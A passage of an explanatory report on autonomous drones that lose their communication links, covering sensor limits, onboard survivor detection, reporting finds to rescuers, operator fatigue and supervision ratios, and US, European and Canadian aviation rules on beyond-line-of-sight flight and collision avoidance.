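| Darkness | Ordinary cameras have little to track | Lights, lidar or a thermal camera | Lights use battery power |
| Smoke | Ordinary cameras can't see through it | A thermal camera | Its picture can freeze for up to a second |
| Thin wires and rods | They disappear from a coarse map | Use smaller cubes near the drone | More computing, and the software may not know where it needs them |
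| Rain and wet surfaces | Thermal contrast fades and reflections mislead sensors | An ordinary camera | It needs light and clear air |
| Plain walls | Odometry has nothing to track | Fly slowly or add markers | Slow flight uses up the battery |

The thermal camera regularly freezes to recalibrate itself. Stone and colleagues say this takes 0.25 to 1 second, during which a drone travelling at 30 metres per second flies 7.5 to 30 metres without a usable picture.

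Several conditions can also occur together. In a burning building, a thermal camera works better in the smoke, but water from the fire hoses makes it less useful. Combining sensors helps because they are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time, though each one adds weight. Open water is also difficult because moving waves give a camera few fixed points to track.

D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Not Losing Your Way*, propose that a drone in a plain corridor should make its own landmarks by dropping markers or touching the wall to leave a mark. Across 900 simulated runs, slower flight and active marking were associated with fewer breakdowns in the position estimate. In a real corridor, with five runs per configuration, the method cut the position error by about 35%. However, an external tracking system controlled the flight, so the drone didn't depend on its own estimate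 to keep clear of the walls.

### Detecting people and damage on board

Detection software can miss a person or raise a false alarm. Researchers usually report *recall*, the share of real people the software finds, so a recall of 90% means it misses 10% of them.

*AegisBench* (2026) tested three types of detector on two standard collections of aerial rescue images. Published results on these collections are strong, but the images were taken in calm, clear weather and good light. In low light, all three detectors missed every person. Changing the confidence threshold made no difference, and real night images from drones gave a similar result. A drone that can navigate a dark tunnel by lidar may therefore fail to detect a person lying in it.

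In the Subterranean Challenge, the three Czech drones captured seven objects on camera, but their software did not report all of them correctly to the operator. The detector missed one, a survivor whose sleeve was visible in three blurred frames. That is a miss rate of 14%, but with only seven objects, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%. The detector spotted a phone in one frame, but the software discarded the detection because it required four. The software detected a second survivor in 60 frames and located it to within 3 metres, but labelled it a cube and sent the operator the wrong picture.

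The operator therefore had enough information to report four of the seven objects, but neither survivor. Most of this shortfall would not have shown up in a detector's miss rate alone.

The software waited for four detections to limit false alarms. The Czech drones checked images from four cameras five times a second, or 24,000 images in a 20-minute flight. If one image in 1,000 set off a false alarm, the crew would receive 24 false alarms per flight. Manzini and Murphy, cited in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), found that models with excellent benchmark results mistook rocks and tree limbs for people in real searches and also missed real victims.

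*Advising Agent* uses two confidence thresholds for detections. Above the higher one, the drone stops and alerts the operator. Between the two, it scans further and then either dismisses the detection or raises the alert. A drone out of contact could do the same, but it would need a time limit, since otherwise it might hover indefinitely over a false detection, such as a rock, while waiting for the operator to reply.

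*Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) compares predictions of how searches would progress with what the detector found. On the first flight, predicted and actual detections rose in a similar way. The software detected most of the people labelled in the images from the first two missions, but the third had only seven labels, too few to analyse. If such predictions prove reliable elsewhere, they could help a crew decide whether an area needs a second search.

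Software that detects damage on board also has to match each picture to a building, and with 20 metres of drift it might mark the neighbour's house as destroyed. Shrinking images to suit a small onboard computer is risky too, because many damage labels changed when the Helene team reran its model on full-size images.

Detection also uses computing power that the drone needs for flying. Petrlík and colleagues chose a small detector because larger ones ran too slowly on their aircraft, and they warn that an overloaded computer can make the drone behave unpredictably.

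### Getting a find to the rescuers

Suppose a drone with a 20-minute battery finds an injured person after 6 minutes, 3 minutes' flight from the nearest place with a radio signal. If it keeps searching and the crew reads its results after landing, they learn about the person after 20 minutes. With a piloted drone that stayed in contact, the crew would have learned after 12 minutes, 8 minutes sooner, even if the drone took twice as long to reach the person.

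If the drone flies straight back into radio range, the crew hears of a detection after 9 minutes, and autonomy has saved 3 minutes. But each false alarm then means a 6-minute round trip, and three would use up almost the whole battery. The drone should therefore take a closer look before it turns back, and the crew should decide before take-off how likely a detection must be to be correct before the drone returns.

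When a drone reconnects, it should first send what it found, where and when it found it, how uncertain the position is, and two or three pictures. Petrlík and colleagues' drones sent one picture per find, and the team missed a survivor because a drone sent the wrong picture. Over a 100-kilobit-per-second connection, a 50-kilobyte picture takes 4 seconds to send, while the 8 GB from a typical Hurricane Ian mission would take more than a week.

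Next, the crew needs the drone's position, battery level and planned route, in case it loses contact again. The crew then needs a map of what the drone has and hasn't searched, so that they don't mistake an unsearched room for an empty one. They can get the full video after the drone lands.

The drone should store everything it can, including the original images, since a person may spot somebody the software missed. It should also keep its position history, so that the crew can move the finds on the map if they later correct the drift in its position estimates. It shouldn't delete a report until the crew has confirmed receiving it.

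One drone can carry another's findings. Petrlík and colleagues' drones exchange compact maps that describe open space as a set of boxes and record how much of each box's surfaces the cameras have seen, so other drones don't search the same places again. The drones can also use radio relays dropped by ground robots, or land and act as relays themselves. In one simulated run, the relays saved a drone from flying an extra 500 metres back to the entrance.

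In 2020, UMD AGRC, a rotorcraft research centre at the University of Maryland, announced research into drones that pass data to each other whenever they meet. If one is lost, another may still bring back the lost drone's data. Michael Otte, who leads the work, also wants to treat a drone's failure to return from a known route as evidence of possible danger there, although the drone may have broken down. The announcement describes a research programme and gives no field results.

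Breaking off too often to report can slow a drone's search. *RF-Modulated Adaptive Communication Improves Multi-Agent Robotic Exploration* (2026) describes 160 simulations in each environment. Robots that made a full return for every transmission explored most slowly, while a method that adapted to the signal and the amount of data was up to 51.7% faster. *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows* (2026) schedules times for contact but lets a robot skip them when reconnecting would be too inefficient, and reports up to 23% less exploration time.

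Both measure how quickly the robots explore, so a robot that never reports might score very well. A rescue team cares more about how soon it hears of a survivor. *FlyKites* (2025) comes closer to what rescuers need. Its robots meet in pairs to exchange data, and one of them has to return to the operator within a set delay. A sensible plan would keep such a deadline and also have a robot return immediately if it finds convincing evidence of a survivor.

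### Planners tested in simulation or still proposed

Some researchers want software that understands the broader mission to direct the search. In *UAVs Meet LLMs*, Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025) survey early studies that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for drone navigation, perception and planning. They propose a roadmap towards drones that reason, remember and use tools, but acknowledge that most drones still depend on human operators.

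*A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling* (2026) describes a language-model agent that assigns drones to parts of a search area and only sends drones with enough energy in reserve. However, the agent plans from the search results and flight status of all the drones, and a drone that is out of contact can't send this information or receive a new task.

*Mission Capability-Aware UAV Swarm Coordination for Autonomous Disaster Response* (Shakeel, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a similar dependency. A high-altitude aircraft surveys the disaster, divides it into regions and moves drones between them by radio. The researchers tested this only in simulation. Their software waits until the AI model's average confidence in each region reaches 0.90, but the model produces that score itself, and the score can be high even when the model is wrong. The high-altitude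 aircraft might well survive a flood that destroys the phone masts, but it adds a radio link that could also fail.

A disconnected drone has to run its planner on board. To justify using more computing than the simple scoring rule Petrlík and colleagues used, a planner should find more people or report them sooner. Researchers could test this by flying a drone with each planner through the same building with the link switched off. A language model might do better when the crew's instructions are vague, such as "she was last seen near the stairs". It would still need run-time assurance, a simple, verified monitor that makes the drone turn back while it has enough battery to return.

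## Deciding what to expect of the operator

Even a drone that flies well by itself needs an operator to prepare it before take-off and deal with it when contact returns. Supporters of autonomy also argue that operators are often unprepared, so the software should do more of their work.

This argument doesn't depend on lost communication. While the link is down, an excellent pilot can do no more than a poor one. An unprepared operator does harm when the drone can receive instructions, for example by storing a bad home point before the flight or by taking over after a reconnection without checking what the drone is doing.

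### Why operators are unprepared

Some operators lack training. The Hurricane Ian squad that shot video when it needed overhead stills didn't know how to make a map. A course would fix this, and a team leader can find out in advance whether a pilot needs one by asking them to map a car park and checking the result.

Other operators are competent pilots on an unfamiliar mission. According to Schleich and colleagues, trained pilots control the drones directly in most disaster-response operations, and autonomous flights mostly stay high enough to avoid obstacles. A pilot who has inspected hundreds of roofs may therefore never have flown down a stairwell, and their certificate won't show whether they have. Better obstacle avoidance would help, as would sending somebody who has flown indoors.

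Fatigue and stress affect even operators who know exactly what to do. Drone pilots can get very tired even though they work on the ground. *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System Crewmembers* (Tvaryanas et al., 2008) found no significant fall in reported fatigue among American military crews about a year after an earlier survey, although their shifts had changed between the two. More training is a poor remedy for exhaustion. Shorter shifts and a second pilot are better, and an automatic return on low battery is a useful backstop because it works equally well at any hour.

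Even a trained, experienced and rested pilot can be unready for a sudden takeover. Suppose a drone is flying towards a crane at 15 metres per second and is 90 metres away when its software hands control to the pilot. The pilot has six seconds to notice the alert, work out which way the drone is pointing and send a command before the drone hits the crane.

A multicopter that stops and hovers before it signals for help gives the pilot minutes instead of seconds to respond. This takes only a little flight autonomy and is much safer than relying on a person to react instantly.

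To find out which of these problems a programme has, an operator should record them separately. "Pilot error" in an incident log could mean that the pilot needed more training, more sleep or more time to respond.

### How automation affects attention and skill

Automation can also make operators less prepared. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who then gets the hardest problems with less practice than before. A drone supervisor might watch hundreds of uneventful flights and then have to bring home an aircraft with a weak motor in a gale.

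*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft reasonably well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

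Those are the skills a drone pilot needs after a reconnection. But the airline pilots had learned to fly by hand before they came to rely on automation. Someone hired to supervise delivery drones may never have learned, and refresher flights won't restore a skill the employer never taught.

Operators also lose attention when they have little to do. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), participants supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and participants spent almost half the time distracted. Yet four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session, and one of them did well by checking the screen at regular intervals. That habit works if a drone can wait a few minutes for an answer, but the drone approaching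 the crane can't wait that long.

Automation helps when operators are busy. In *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2005), Dixon, Wickens and Chang describe an experiment in which 36 licensed pilots flew one or two simulated military drones while navigating, searching for targets and watching for system faults. An autopilot improved navigation and the target search. Spoken alerts about system faults, which leave the flying to the pilot, improved fault detection and navigation but not the target search. The automation was reliable, so the results don't show what happens when an autopilot fails.

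Most emergency pilots face a different problem from commercial supervisors. A fire service's pilots fly by hand but may do so only a few times a month, whereas a delivery supervisor may be on shift every day and hardly ever touch the controls.

Supervising more aircraft can partly offset this loss of practice. Suppose one flight in 1,000 needs a person to take over and each flight lasts half an hour. A pilot who supervises one drone at a time oversees two flights an hour and takes over about once every 500 working hours, or roughly every three months. A pilot supervising ten drones would take over once every 50 hours, and one supervising fifty, once every 10 hours. The pilot with fifty drones would get regular practice in emergencies, but would have to handle each one while 49 other drones were in the air.

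American rules may soon rely less on individual pilots' qualifications. In the preamble to its proposed rule for flights beyond visual line of sight, quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), the FAA argues against requiring pilot certificates, citing the increased autonomy of drones. This argument is reasonable for routine flights, in which the supervisor does very little, but weaker for the rare flight in which the supervisor has to do a great deal. Without required certificates, the employer's own training and checks would matter more.

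### Approved supervision ratios

A drone pilot may normally fly only one aircraft at a time. The United States and Australia make exceptions, some of them large, for operators that satisfy the regulator.

Wing, Alphabet's drone-delivery company, has regulatory approval in Australia for one pilot to oversee up to 50 drones in the air, according to Warwick's trade-press report on its service in greater Melbourne, *Australia Leads Wing’s Latest Drone Delivery Expansion*. In the United States, the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver Number 107W-2025-01959* (2025) also allowed Wing 50 aircraft per pilot, but only in places closed to everyone not taking part in the operation, which excludes ordinary suburbs.

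The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver Number 107W-2025-03912* (2025) lets Zipline, another delivery company, fly up to ten aircraft per pilot. The waiver restricts access in the same way and requires the pilot to be inside the operating area. Zipline must post enough observers to watch the airspace for at least two miles around each drone, and it can't carry other people's goods for payment. The ten-aircraft limit is therefore evidence about test flying, but only weak evidence of how many customer deliveries one person can supervise.

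Australian Aviation reports that Swoop Aero, an Australian company that delivers medical supplies, planned for one pilot to oversee up to 30 drones across three continents. Australia's regulator had approved the company's remote operations centre, but the 30-drone figure was the company's own target.

| Operator | Aircraft per pilot | Basis | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing, Australia | 50 | Regulatory approval, reported by Warwick | Delivery service |
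| Wing, United States | 50 | FAA waiver, 28 May to 31 August 2025 | Restricted areas, preplanned routes |
| Zipline, United States | 10 | FAA waiver, 19 November 2025 to 2 July 2027 | Restricted areas, observers, no paid deliveries |
| Swoop Aero | 30 | Company plan | Remote operations centre |

Both American waivers attach conditions to the ratios they allow. They require preplanned routes, geofences, backup control and transmission systems, and an independent flight termination system on every drone. The control station must alert the pilot to a lost link and have automatic emergency actions set up in advance. A company that copied the ratio of 50 without these conditions would be running a much riskier operation.

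*Applying for approval to conduct one-to-many RPA operations* (2024), guidance from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), warns that a pilot supervising many drones may struggle to keep track of those in separate places, or to find the one with a fault. More aircraft also mean more faults. If each half-hour flight has a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing its link, as in the earlier fleet example, a pilot supervising fifty drones has about a 40% chance of at least one lost link every half hour.

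CASA warns that sometimes the only safe choice is to terminate the flight of every drone at once. That may be acceptable at a light show, where an empty buffer surrounds the display, but dropping fifty delivery drones on a suburb would be far too dangerous.

The system that Schleich and colleagues built lets one operator supervise several drones in a search, but a safety pilot has to authorize the autonomous functions on the hand-held controller and can take back control by moving the sticks. A fire chief comparing this system's ratio of people to drones with that of manual flight should count the safety pilots as well as the operator.

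### Labour cost as the reason for high ratios

Companies have a strong reason to raise these ratios even if their links never fail. A person who supervises one half-hour delivery at a time spends 30 minutes on each parcel. Supervising ten at once cuts that to 3 minutes, and supervising fifty cuts it to 36 seconds. For cheap parcels, the time saved may determine whether the service can make money.

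The industry's history supports this explanation. In April 2021 the FAA allowed UPS Flight Forward, the parcel company's drone subsidiary, to use remote pilots without commercial pilot certificates. AIN (2021), an aviation trade outlet, described the decision as a possible precedent for an industry that expected to grow too fast to find enough trained staff. Zipline later won permission to make deliveries beyond visual line of sight without ground observers watching the sky. FLYING's *Zipline Drone Delivery Secures Latest BVLOS Approval in Wave of FAA Exemptions* describes the benefit as a service that is more affordable and easier to expand.

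The regulator has similar aims. According to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, the FAA wants its rules to make these flights safe, scalable and "economically viable". The FAA expected the American commercial fleet to grow from just over a million drones at the end of 2025 to 1.18 million in 2029.

None of these sources gives lost communication as the reason for having fewer people per drone. Both waivers require the pilot to survey the site before operations and confirm that the command signal is strong enough along the entire route, which suggests that their aim is not to cope with places where links fail.

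Saving labour is a legitimate reason to automate. Cheaper flights could let a clinic order blood it would otherwise do without, and an emergency team with two pilots and five drones can't hire more pilots in time. But a company that wants approval for fifty drones per pilot should defend that ratio on grounds of cost or staffing. The risk of losing the link is a reason to give each drone a contingency plan, not a reason to make one person responsible for fifty of them.

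### The fan-out formula and shared failures

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for how many machines one person can manage, which they call the *fan-out*:

aircraft per person = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a drone can safely go without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If a drone can run alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, the formula gives 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10 aircraft per operator. The operator looks after the other nine while the first flies, then returns to it just as it needs help again.

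This is a best case because it assumes that the operator is busy every minute and that no two drones need attention at once. If each of the ten drones instead needs attention at random for a tenth of the time, two or more will need it at once about a quarter of the time. With five drones, this falls to about 8% of the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) also counts the time drones spend waiting in a queue, waiting for the operator to notice a problem, and waiting for the operator to work out what is going on. Including these waits lowers the number of aircraft a person can manage.

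A network failure is worse because it affects all ten drones at the same time. Suppose they hover until contact returns, and each then needs a minute of the operator's attention. The last drone waits nine minutes for its turn. If the outage lasted five minutes, that drone has hovered for 14 minutes in total. In the earlier headwind example, the drone needed 14 minutes of battery for its entire return.

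| Aircraft per person | Supervision time per half-hour flight | Wait for the last drone after a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | None |
| 5 | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 30 | 1 minute | 29 minutes |
| 50 | 36 seconds | 49 minutes |

Most of the labour saving comes from the first ten drones per operator. Going from one drone to ten saves 27 minutes of supervision per flight, while going from ten to fifty saves another 2 minutes 24 seconds and adds 40 minutes to the longest wait. Unless operators' pay is a very large part of the cost of a flight, a company loses little by stopping at ten.

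The same formula can work for a shared failure, with neglect time replaced by the time a drone can safely wait after contact returns. If the drones can wait 3 minutes and each needs 1 minute of attention, one person can handle 3 ÷ 1 + 1 = 4 drones, so ten drones need three people. If a flustered operator takes 2 minutes per drone, the limit falls to two (2.5 rounded down), and ten drones need five people.

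The extra staff don't all have to watch screens all day. An FAA document on UPS Flight Forward describes a planned remote operations centre with several pilot stations and a supervisor's station. Such a centre could assign people to whichever drones need help. But the extra staff must reach their stations within the 3 minutes, and a power cut at the centre would affect everyone there.

A higher ratio is defensible if the drones can finish their contingency plans without help. If all fifty can fly to suitable sites and land while the network is down, the operator has no queue to clear when the network returns. Drones may still have to queue at the landing sites. If ten return to one pad at once and each occupies it for a minute, the last has to wait nine minutes in the air, however skilled the operator is.

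One pilot cannot take over fifty drones as soon as contact returns, so the drones have to fly autonomously for much longer than the outage lasts. With one pilot per drone, they would need to do so only until contact returned.

According to *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), the proposed American rule would bar a company from giving one person more aircraft than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. The principle is sensible, but "emergency" has to include an emergency on every aircraft at once. The two waivers require that a failure on one drone not endanger the others, but a cellular outage that cuts off all of them is a different problem. Operators and regulators should set supervision ratios for simultaneous failures, based on the longest wait the drones can survive, because the number of drones a person can comfortably manage in routine flight is too high.

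### Using training, drills and displays

Many operator problems have remedies that leave the drone's autonomy unchanged.

| Task | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Flying a mapping survey | A course and a practice map | Little |
| Setting the home point and return height | A second person's check, and a display of the distance home | Conditions that change in flight |
| Taking over after a reconnection | Flight mode, position, battery and switch settings on one screen | Situations that allow only a few seconds |
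| Finding the drone in trouble | Spoken alerts, and a list sorted by battery time left | Too many drones in trouble at once |
| Moving to a spare control station | Labelled plugs and timed practice | Faults that also affect the spare |
| Staying alert through a long shift | Shorter shifts and regular checks | Some lapses of attention |

Some of these cost almost nothing. Labels would have helped at Lydd, where unlabelled plugs slowed the crew while their aircraft circled. A display that showed the distance to home in large figures might have exposed the Ballina mistake before take-off.

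Training for a shared failure is harder to arrange. The two American waivers require pilots to be trained in abnormal procedures, programming and crew coordination, and to demonstrate their skills. But the waivers don't cover training flights, which must follow the ordinary Part 107 rules. A pilot preparing to supervise fifty drones can therefore train with only one real drone at a time, and has to practise a fifty-drone failure in a simulator.

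CASA allows more realistic practice. For higher-risk operations, it generally issues an interim approval for training and testing with many drones in a thinly populated area large enough to contain them all if something goes wrong. An inspector then usually watches the crew on site and checks their emergency procedures and communication, as well as the drones' automatic responses. This tests the people and equipment together, but a crew that knows an inspector is watching will probably be more alert than one six hours into a quiet shift.

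A useful drill would start without warning, late in a shift. The instructor would cut the link to all the simulated drones, restore it after five minutes, and record how long each drone waited for the operator's attention and whether the operator dealt first with those lowest on battery. Several operators should try it, since one good result could be luck. If any drone runs out of battery while waiting, the programme needs more people on shift, fewer drones in the air, or aircraft that can land safely without a command.

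## Meeting aviation rules and keeping clear of crewed aircraft

A drone that can land safely without a command may still hit a helicopter while landing. Regulators therefore consider both harm to people on the ground and collisions with other aircraft when a drone may lose its link. American rules still rely mainly on a pilot who can see the drone to prevent collisions. The FAA has proposed relying on equipment and automation instead, so operators need to know what that equipment fails to detect.

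### American rules today

Under Part 107, the pilot must keep the drone in sight, know its height and direction, and watch the sky for other traffic. eCFR's *Operation near aircraft; right-of-way rules* requires every small drone to "yield the right of way to all aircraft". The usual height limit of 400 feet (about 120 metres) doesn't keep drones and crewed aircraft apart. *Chapter 11. Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*, in the FAA's manual for pilots, warns that helicopters, crop sprayers and military aircraft may fly lower.

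A pilot who loses the control link can't move the drone away from an approaching helicopter, even if they can see it. Part 107 lets the operator decide whether the drone then hovers, returns or lands, as long as it poses no undue hazard. Before take-off, the pilot must check that the control link works and brief the crew on emergency procedures.

The accident-reporting rule is also loose. A pilot must report an accident within ten days if it seriously injures someone, knocks someone unconscious, or does more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. If a drone loses its link and flies home across a helicopter's path, the pilot doesn't have to report it under this rule unless the drone hits something. This is partly why the United States has no reliable figure for how often drones lose their links.

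Most operators need a waiver or an exemption to fly beyond visual line of sight, and must explain how they will detect and avoid other aircraft. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 such waivers, according to GAO. Most relied on ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast), a system in which an aircraft transmits its GPS position, height and speed at least once a second. A drone operator with a receiver can see where that aircraft is.

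Emergency teams may soon have another way to get FAA approval. In April 2026 the FAA explained how it would use a waiver power that Congress granted in 2024. Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* lists infrequent flights of high social value, including disaster relief and search and rescue, among the eligible uses. Applicants needn't prove a benefit to the whole public, but they still have to make a safety case. A rescue team that wants to fly behind a ridge should prepare its lost-link plan and detection method before the storm season, because it will have little time to do so during a flood.

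### The proposed Part 108

Part 108 would replace many of these individual approvals with general rules for flight beyond visual line of sight. The FAA published its proposal on 7 August 2025, and Congress gave it 16 months from then, until 7 December 2026, to issue the final rule. The agency sent that rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still under way as the deadline approached, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The final rule may differ from the proposal.

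The proposed BVLOS rule would require operators to ensure adequate communications coverage where they fly and to have procedures for a lost link, according to a government fact sheet reported in Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. Duquette objects in *Clear Words, Safer Skies* that the proposal sets no threshold for "adequate". This matters because a company could call a route adequate when the link works for 99% of the flight, even if it always drops in the valley that rescue helicopters use. A useful threshold would limit the longest gap in coverage as well as the total, measured at the height where the drone will fly.

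The proposal assumes a lot of automation. Its preamble, quoted by DroneXL, describes an industry that relies "on technology rather than human interaction or intervention to ensure safe flight". Losing the link affects highly automated drones less because their supervisors do little. But a supervisor may know something that the drone doesn't, such as that an air ambulance is about to land in a field, and can't send a warning without the link.

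An operations supervisor would be responsible for the operation, and the company would judge whether that person was qualified. A flight coordinator, who could monitor several drones at once, would have "tactical oversight" of the aircraft, in the words of *part 108 explained*, a guide from the training company Pilot Institute. During a lost link, the coordinator can help most by telling air traffic control or the official running a rescue where the drone is and what it will do next.

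Keeping clear of crewed aircraft depends on knowing where the drone is. GAO reports that operators would have to be able to determine each drone's location and height throughout the flight, and keep records of both. A drone whose downlink has failed can't send its location or height. A separate tracker on a different link would solve this. Without one, the operator can estimate the position from the contingency plan, but the estimate will be wrong if the drone has strayed from the plan, which is when the operator most needs to know where it is.

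The most disputed change concerns right of way. The official text in FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) would give Part 108 operators "presumptive right-of-way over manned aircraft", with four exceptions. The drone would have to yield:

- to an aircraft broadcasting its position by ADS-B or an approved alternative device;
- to any crewed aircraft in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busy airports;
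- to an aircraft taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport;
- to any crewed aircraft over Category 5 areas, the most densely populated.

Under the FAA's proposed rule, drones would need equipment to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position only when flying in Class B or C airspace or over Category 5 areas. Elsewhere, the pilot of a crop-spraying aircraft without a transmitter would have to give way to a drone that may be too small to see. The National Agricultural Aviation Association objects in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft".

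More than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments on the FAA's proposal discussed right of way. Many commenters wanted crewed aircraft to carry transmitters, and some called this the only workable way to prevent collisions. A smaller group said drone companies should bear more of the cost because they are the newcomers. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B transmitters on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet, but rejected this as too costly and burdensome. In January 2026 it reopened the proposal for comment for 14 days, asking about cheaper devices and whether they could warn a pilot when they stop working.

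In *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, Badgi (2026) argues that Part 108 could transform emergency response, but that much depends on getting the safety architecture right. One weakness is that a drone at a disaster would probably have the right of way over a rescue helicopter that isn't broadcasting its position, and wouldn't need equipment to detect it. A flooded mountain valley is unlikely to be in Class B or C airspace or a Category 5 area, and a helicopter hovering over a roof isn't landing at a heliport, so the drone wouldn't have to yield on those grounds.

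The FAA has recognised part of this problem. In 2022 its advisory committee recommended that aircraft without transmitters should yield to drones. The agency told GAO that the recommendation overlooked low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, and police and defence crews who may switch theirs off. The FAA's own proposal adds protected places, but outside those places, a helicopter that isn't broadcasting is in much the same position as under the committee's plan.

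### Risk assessment in Europe, and Canada's pilot certificates

The European Union requires more evidence for flights that pose a greater risk of harm. A drone that stays in sight and below 120 metres often needs no individual approval. For most flights beyond visual line of sight, the operator applies to the national authority, usually with a *Specific Operations Risk Assessment* (SORA). JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed the method, and EASA adopted edition 2.5 in 2025.

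The operator first scores the risk on the ground, using a table based on the drone's size and speed and the density of people below. A drone up to 1 metre across, with a top speed of 25 metres per second, scores 3 where there are fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, 4 where there are fewer than 500, and 5 where there are fewer than 5,000. The operator can lower the score, for example by fitting a parachute to make an impact less dangerous.

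Air risk has four classes, from *a*, where crewed aircraft are very unlikely, to *d*. A low flight in uncontrolled airspace is usually in class *b* over countryside and class *c* over a town. The ground score and air class together give a level from I to VI, which determines how much the operator has to prove about the drone, the crew and the procedures. The small drone is at level II over countryside (ground score 3, class *b*) and level IV over a town (ground score 5, class *c*). For flights beyond visual line of sight, the target is to detect about half of other aircraft in class *b* and about 90% in class *c*.

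SORA's *containment* requirement deals with a drone that leaves its planned area. The operator defines the space where the drone will normally fly and a margin around it for contingency actions such as a return home, which together form the operational volume. A ground buffer outside this volume covers the area where a falling drone could land. A lost link does not have to count as a loss of control if the drone follows its plan and stays inside the operational volume.

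The operator also has to consider who lives further out, in an area that extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. At 20 metres per second the drone would cover 3.6 km, so the 5 km minimum applies. At 40 metres per second the distance is 7.2 km. If that area contains a crowded town, a larger drone may need a higher level of containment, even if its route crosses only fields.

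At the lowest of three containment levels, no probable failure should take the drone out of the operational volume. Links fail often enough for a lost link to count as probable, so the drone has to stay inside without commands. If it does leave, the operator must end the flight immediately, which a termination command sent over the failed link won't do. At the higher levels, no single failure should take the drone beyond the ground buffer. Containment is meant to prevent accidents like the one in which a British demonstration drone climbed to 8,000 feet after its kill switch failed.

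SORA's approach is more useful than a general demand for adequate coverage because it starts from what happens when coverage fails. Its weakness is that its scores depend on the operator's inputs. A population map may show a park as empty on the day a concert brings in 20,000 people, or miss the rescuers in an evacuated district. In a disaster, the operator has to check who is in the area at the time of the flight.

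Canada's rules rely more on the pilot than the FAA's proposal, which would drop pilot certificates. Since November 2025, pilots who hold a certificate for complex operations and work for a certified operator have been able to make some lower-risk flights beyond visual line of sight without separate approval for each operation. These flights must be in uncontrolled airspace and away from populated areas.

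Canada's 2019 drone regulations also required procedures for a lost link and a flyaway, and barred pilots from operating a drone that they couldn't take control of immediately. The second rule was probably meant to ban drones designed to fly without a pilot able to intervene. Read literally, it would make every lost link a violation, but regulators who required a procedure for lost links are unlikely to have intended that.

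### Detecting other aircraft by broadcast, camera, sound and radar

A person on the ground can watch for aircraft while the drone is in sight. Once it is out of sight, the operator needs observers along the route or technology that detects aircraft. GAO interviewed manufacturers, pilots' groups, researchers and government bodies about the four main methods.

| Method | What it detects | What it can miss | After the command link drops |
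|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B | Aircraft that transmit their position | Aircraft with no transmitter or with it switched off, and signals blocked by hills | Works if the receiver and avoidance software are on the drone |
| Camera | Aircraft visible in the image | Aircraft in cloud or darkness, or mistaken for birds | Works if the camera and software are on the drone |
| Sound | Engines and propellers | Aircraft drowned out by wind or traffic | Works if the microphones and software are on the drone |
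| Ground radar | Aircraft that reflect its radio signal | Aircraft beyond its short range or behind terrain | Can't warn the drone without another link |

Avoiding other aircraft is a clear reason for flight autonomy, because staff on the ground can't direct a drone when its communications link is down. GAO describes a company whose staff use ADS-B in an operations centre to spot nearby aircraft and direct drones around them. If the link fails, those staff may see a helicopter approaching a drone and be unable to move the drone away. Another company's drones carry software that moves them away from aircraft detected by ADS-B or sound.

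How far away a sensor works matters as much as whether it works. Suppose a helicopter flying at 60 metres per second approaches a drone head-on, and the drone is flying at 15 metres per second. They close at 75 metres per second. If the drone needs 20 seconds to confirm the detection, choose a manoeuvre and descend out of the way, it has to detect the helicopter at 1.5 km. A camera that first spots it at 1 km leaves only 13 seconds. An ADS-B signal received at 5 km leaves 67 seconds. (Drone companies told GAO that ADS-B works at a few miles.)

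The sound of a helicopter 2 km away takes about 6 seconds to reach the drone, and the helicopter moves about 350 metres in that time. The conventional radar that GAO compares with ADS-B updates positions every 5 to 12 seconds, during which the helicopter would fly 300 to 720 metres. Software can allow for both delays by predicting the helicopter's path, but the prediction may be wrong if the pilot turns, for example towards a person waving from a roof.

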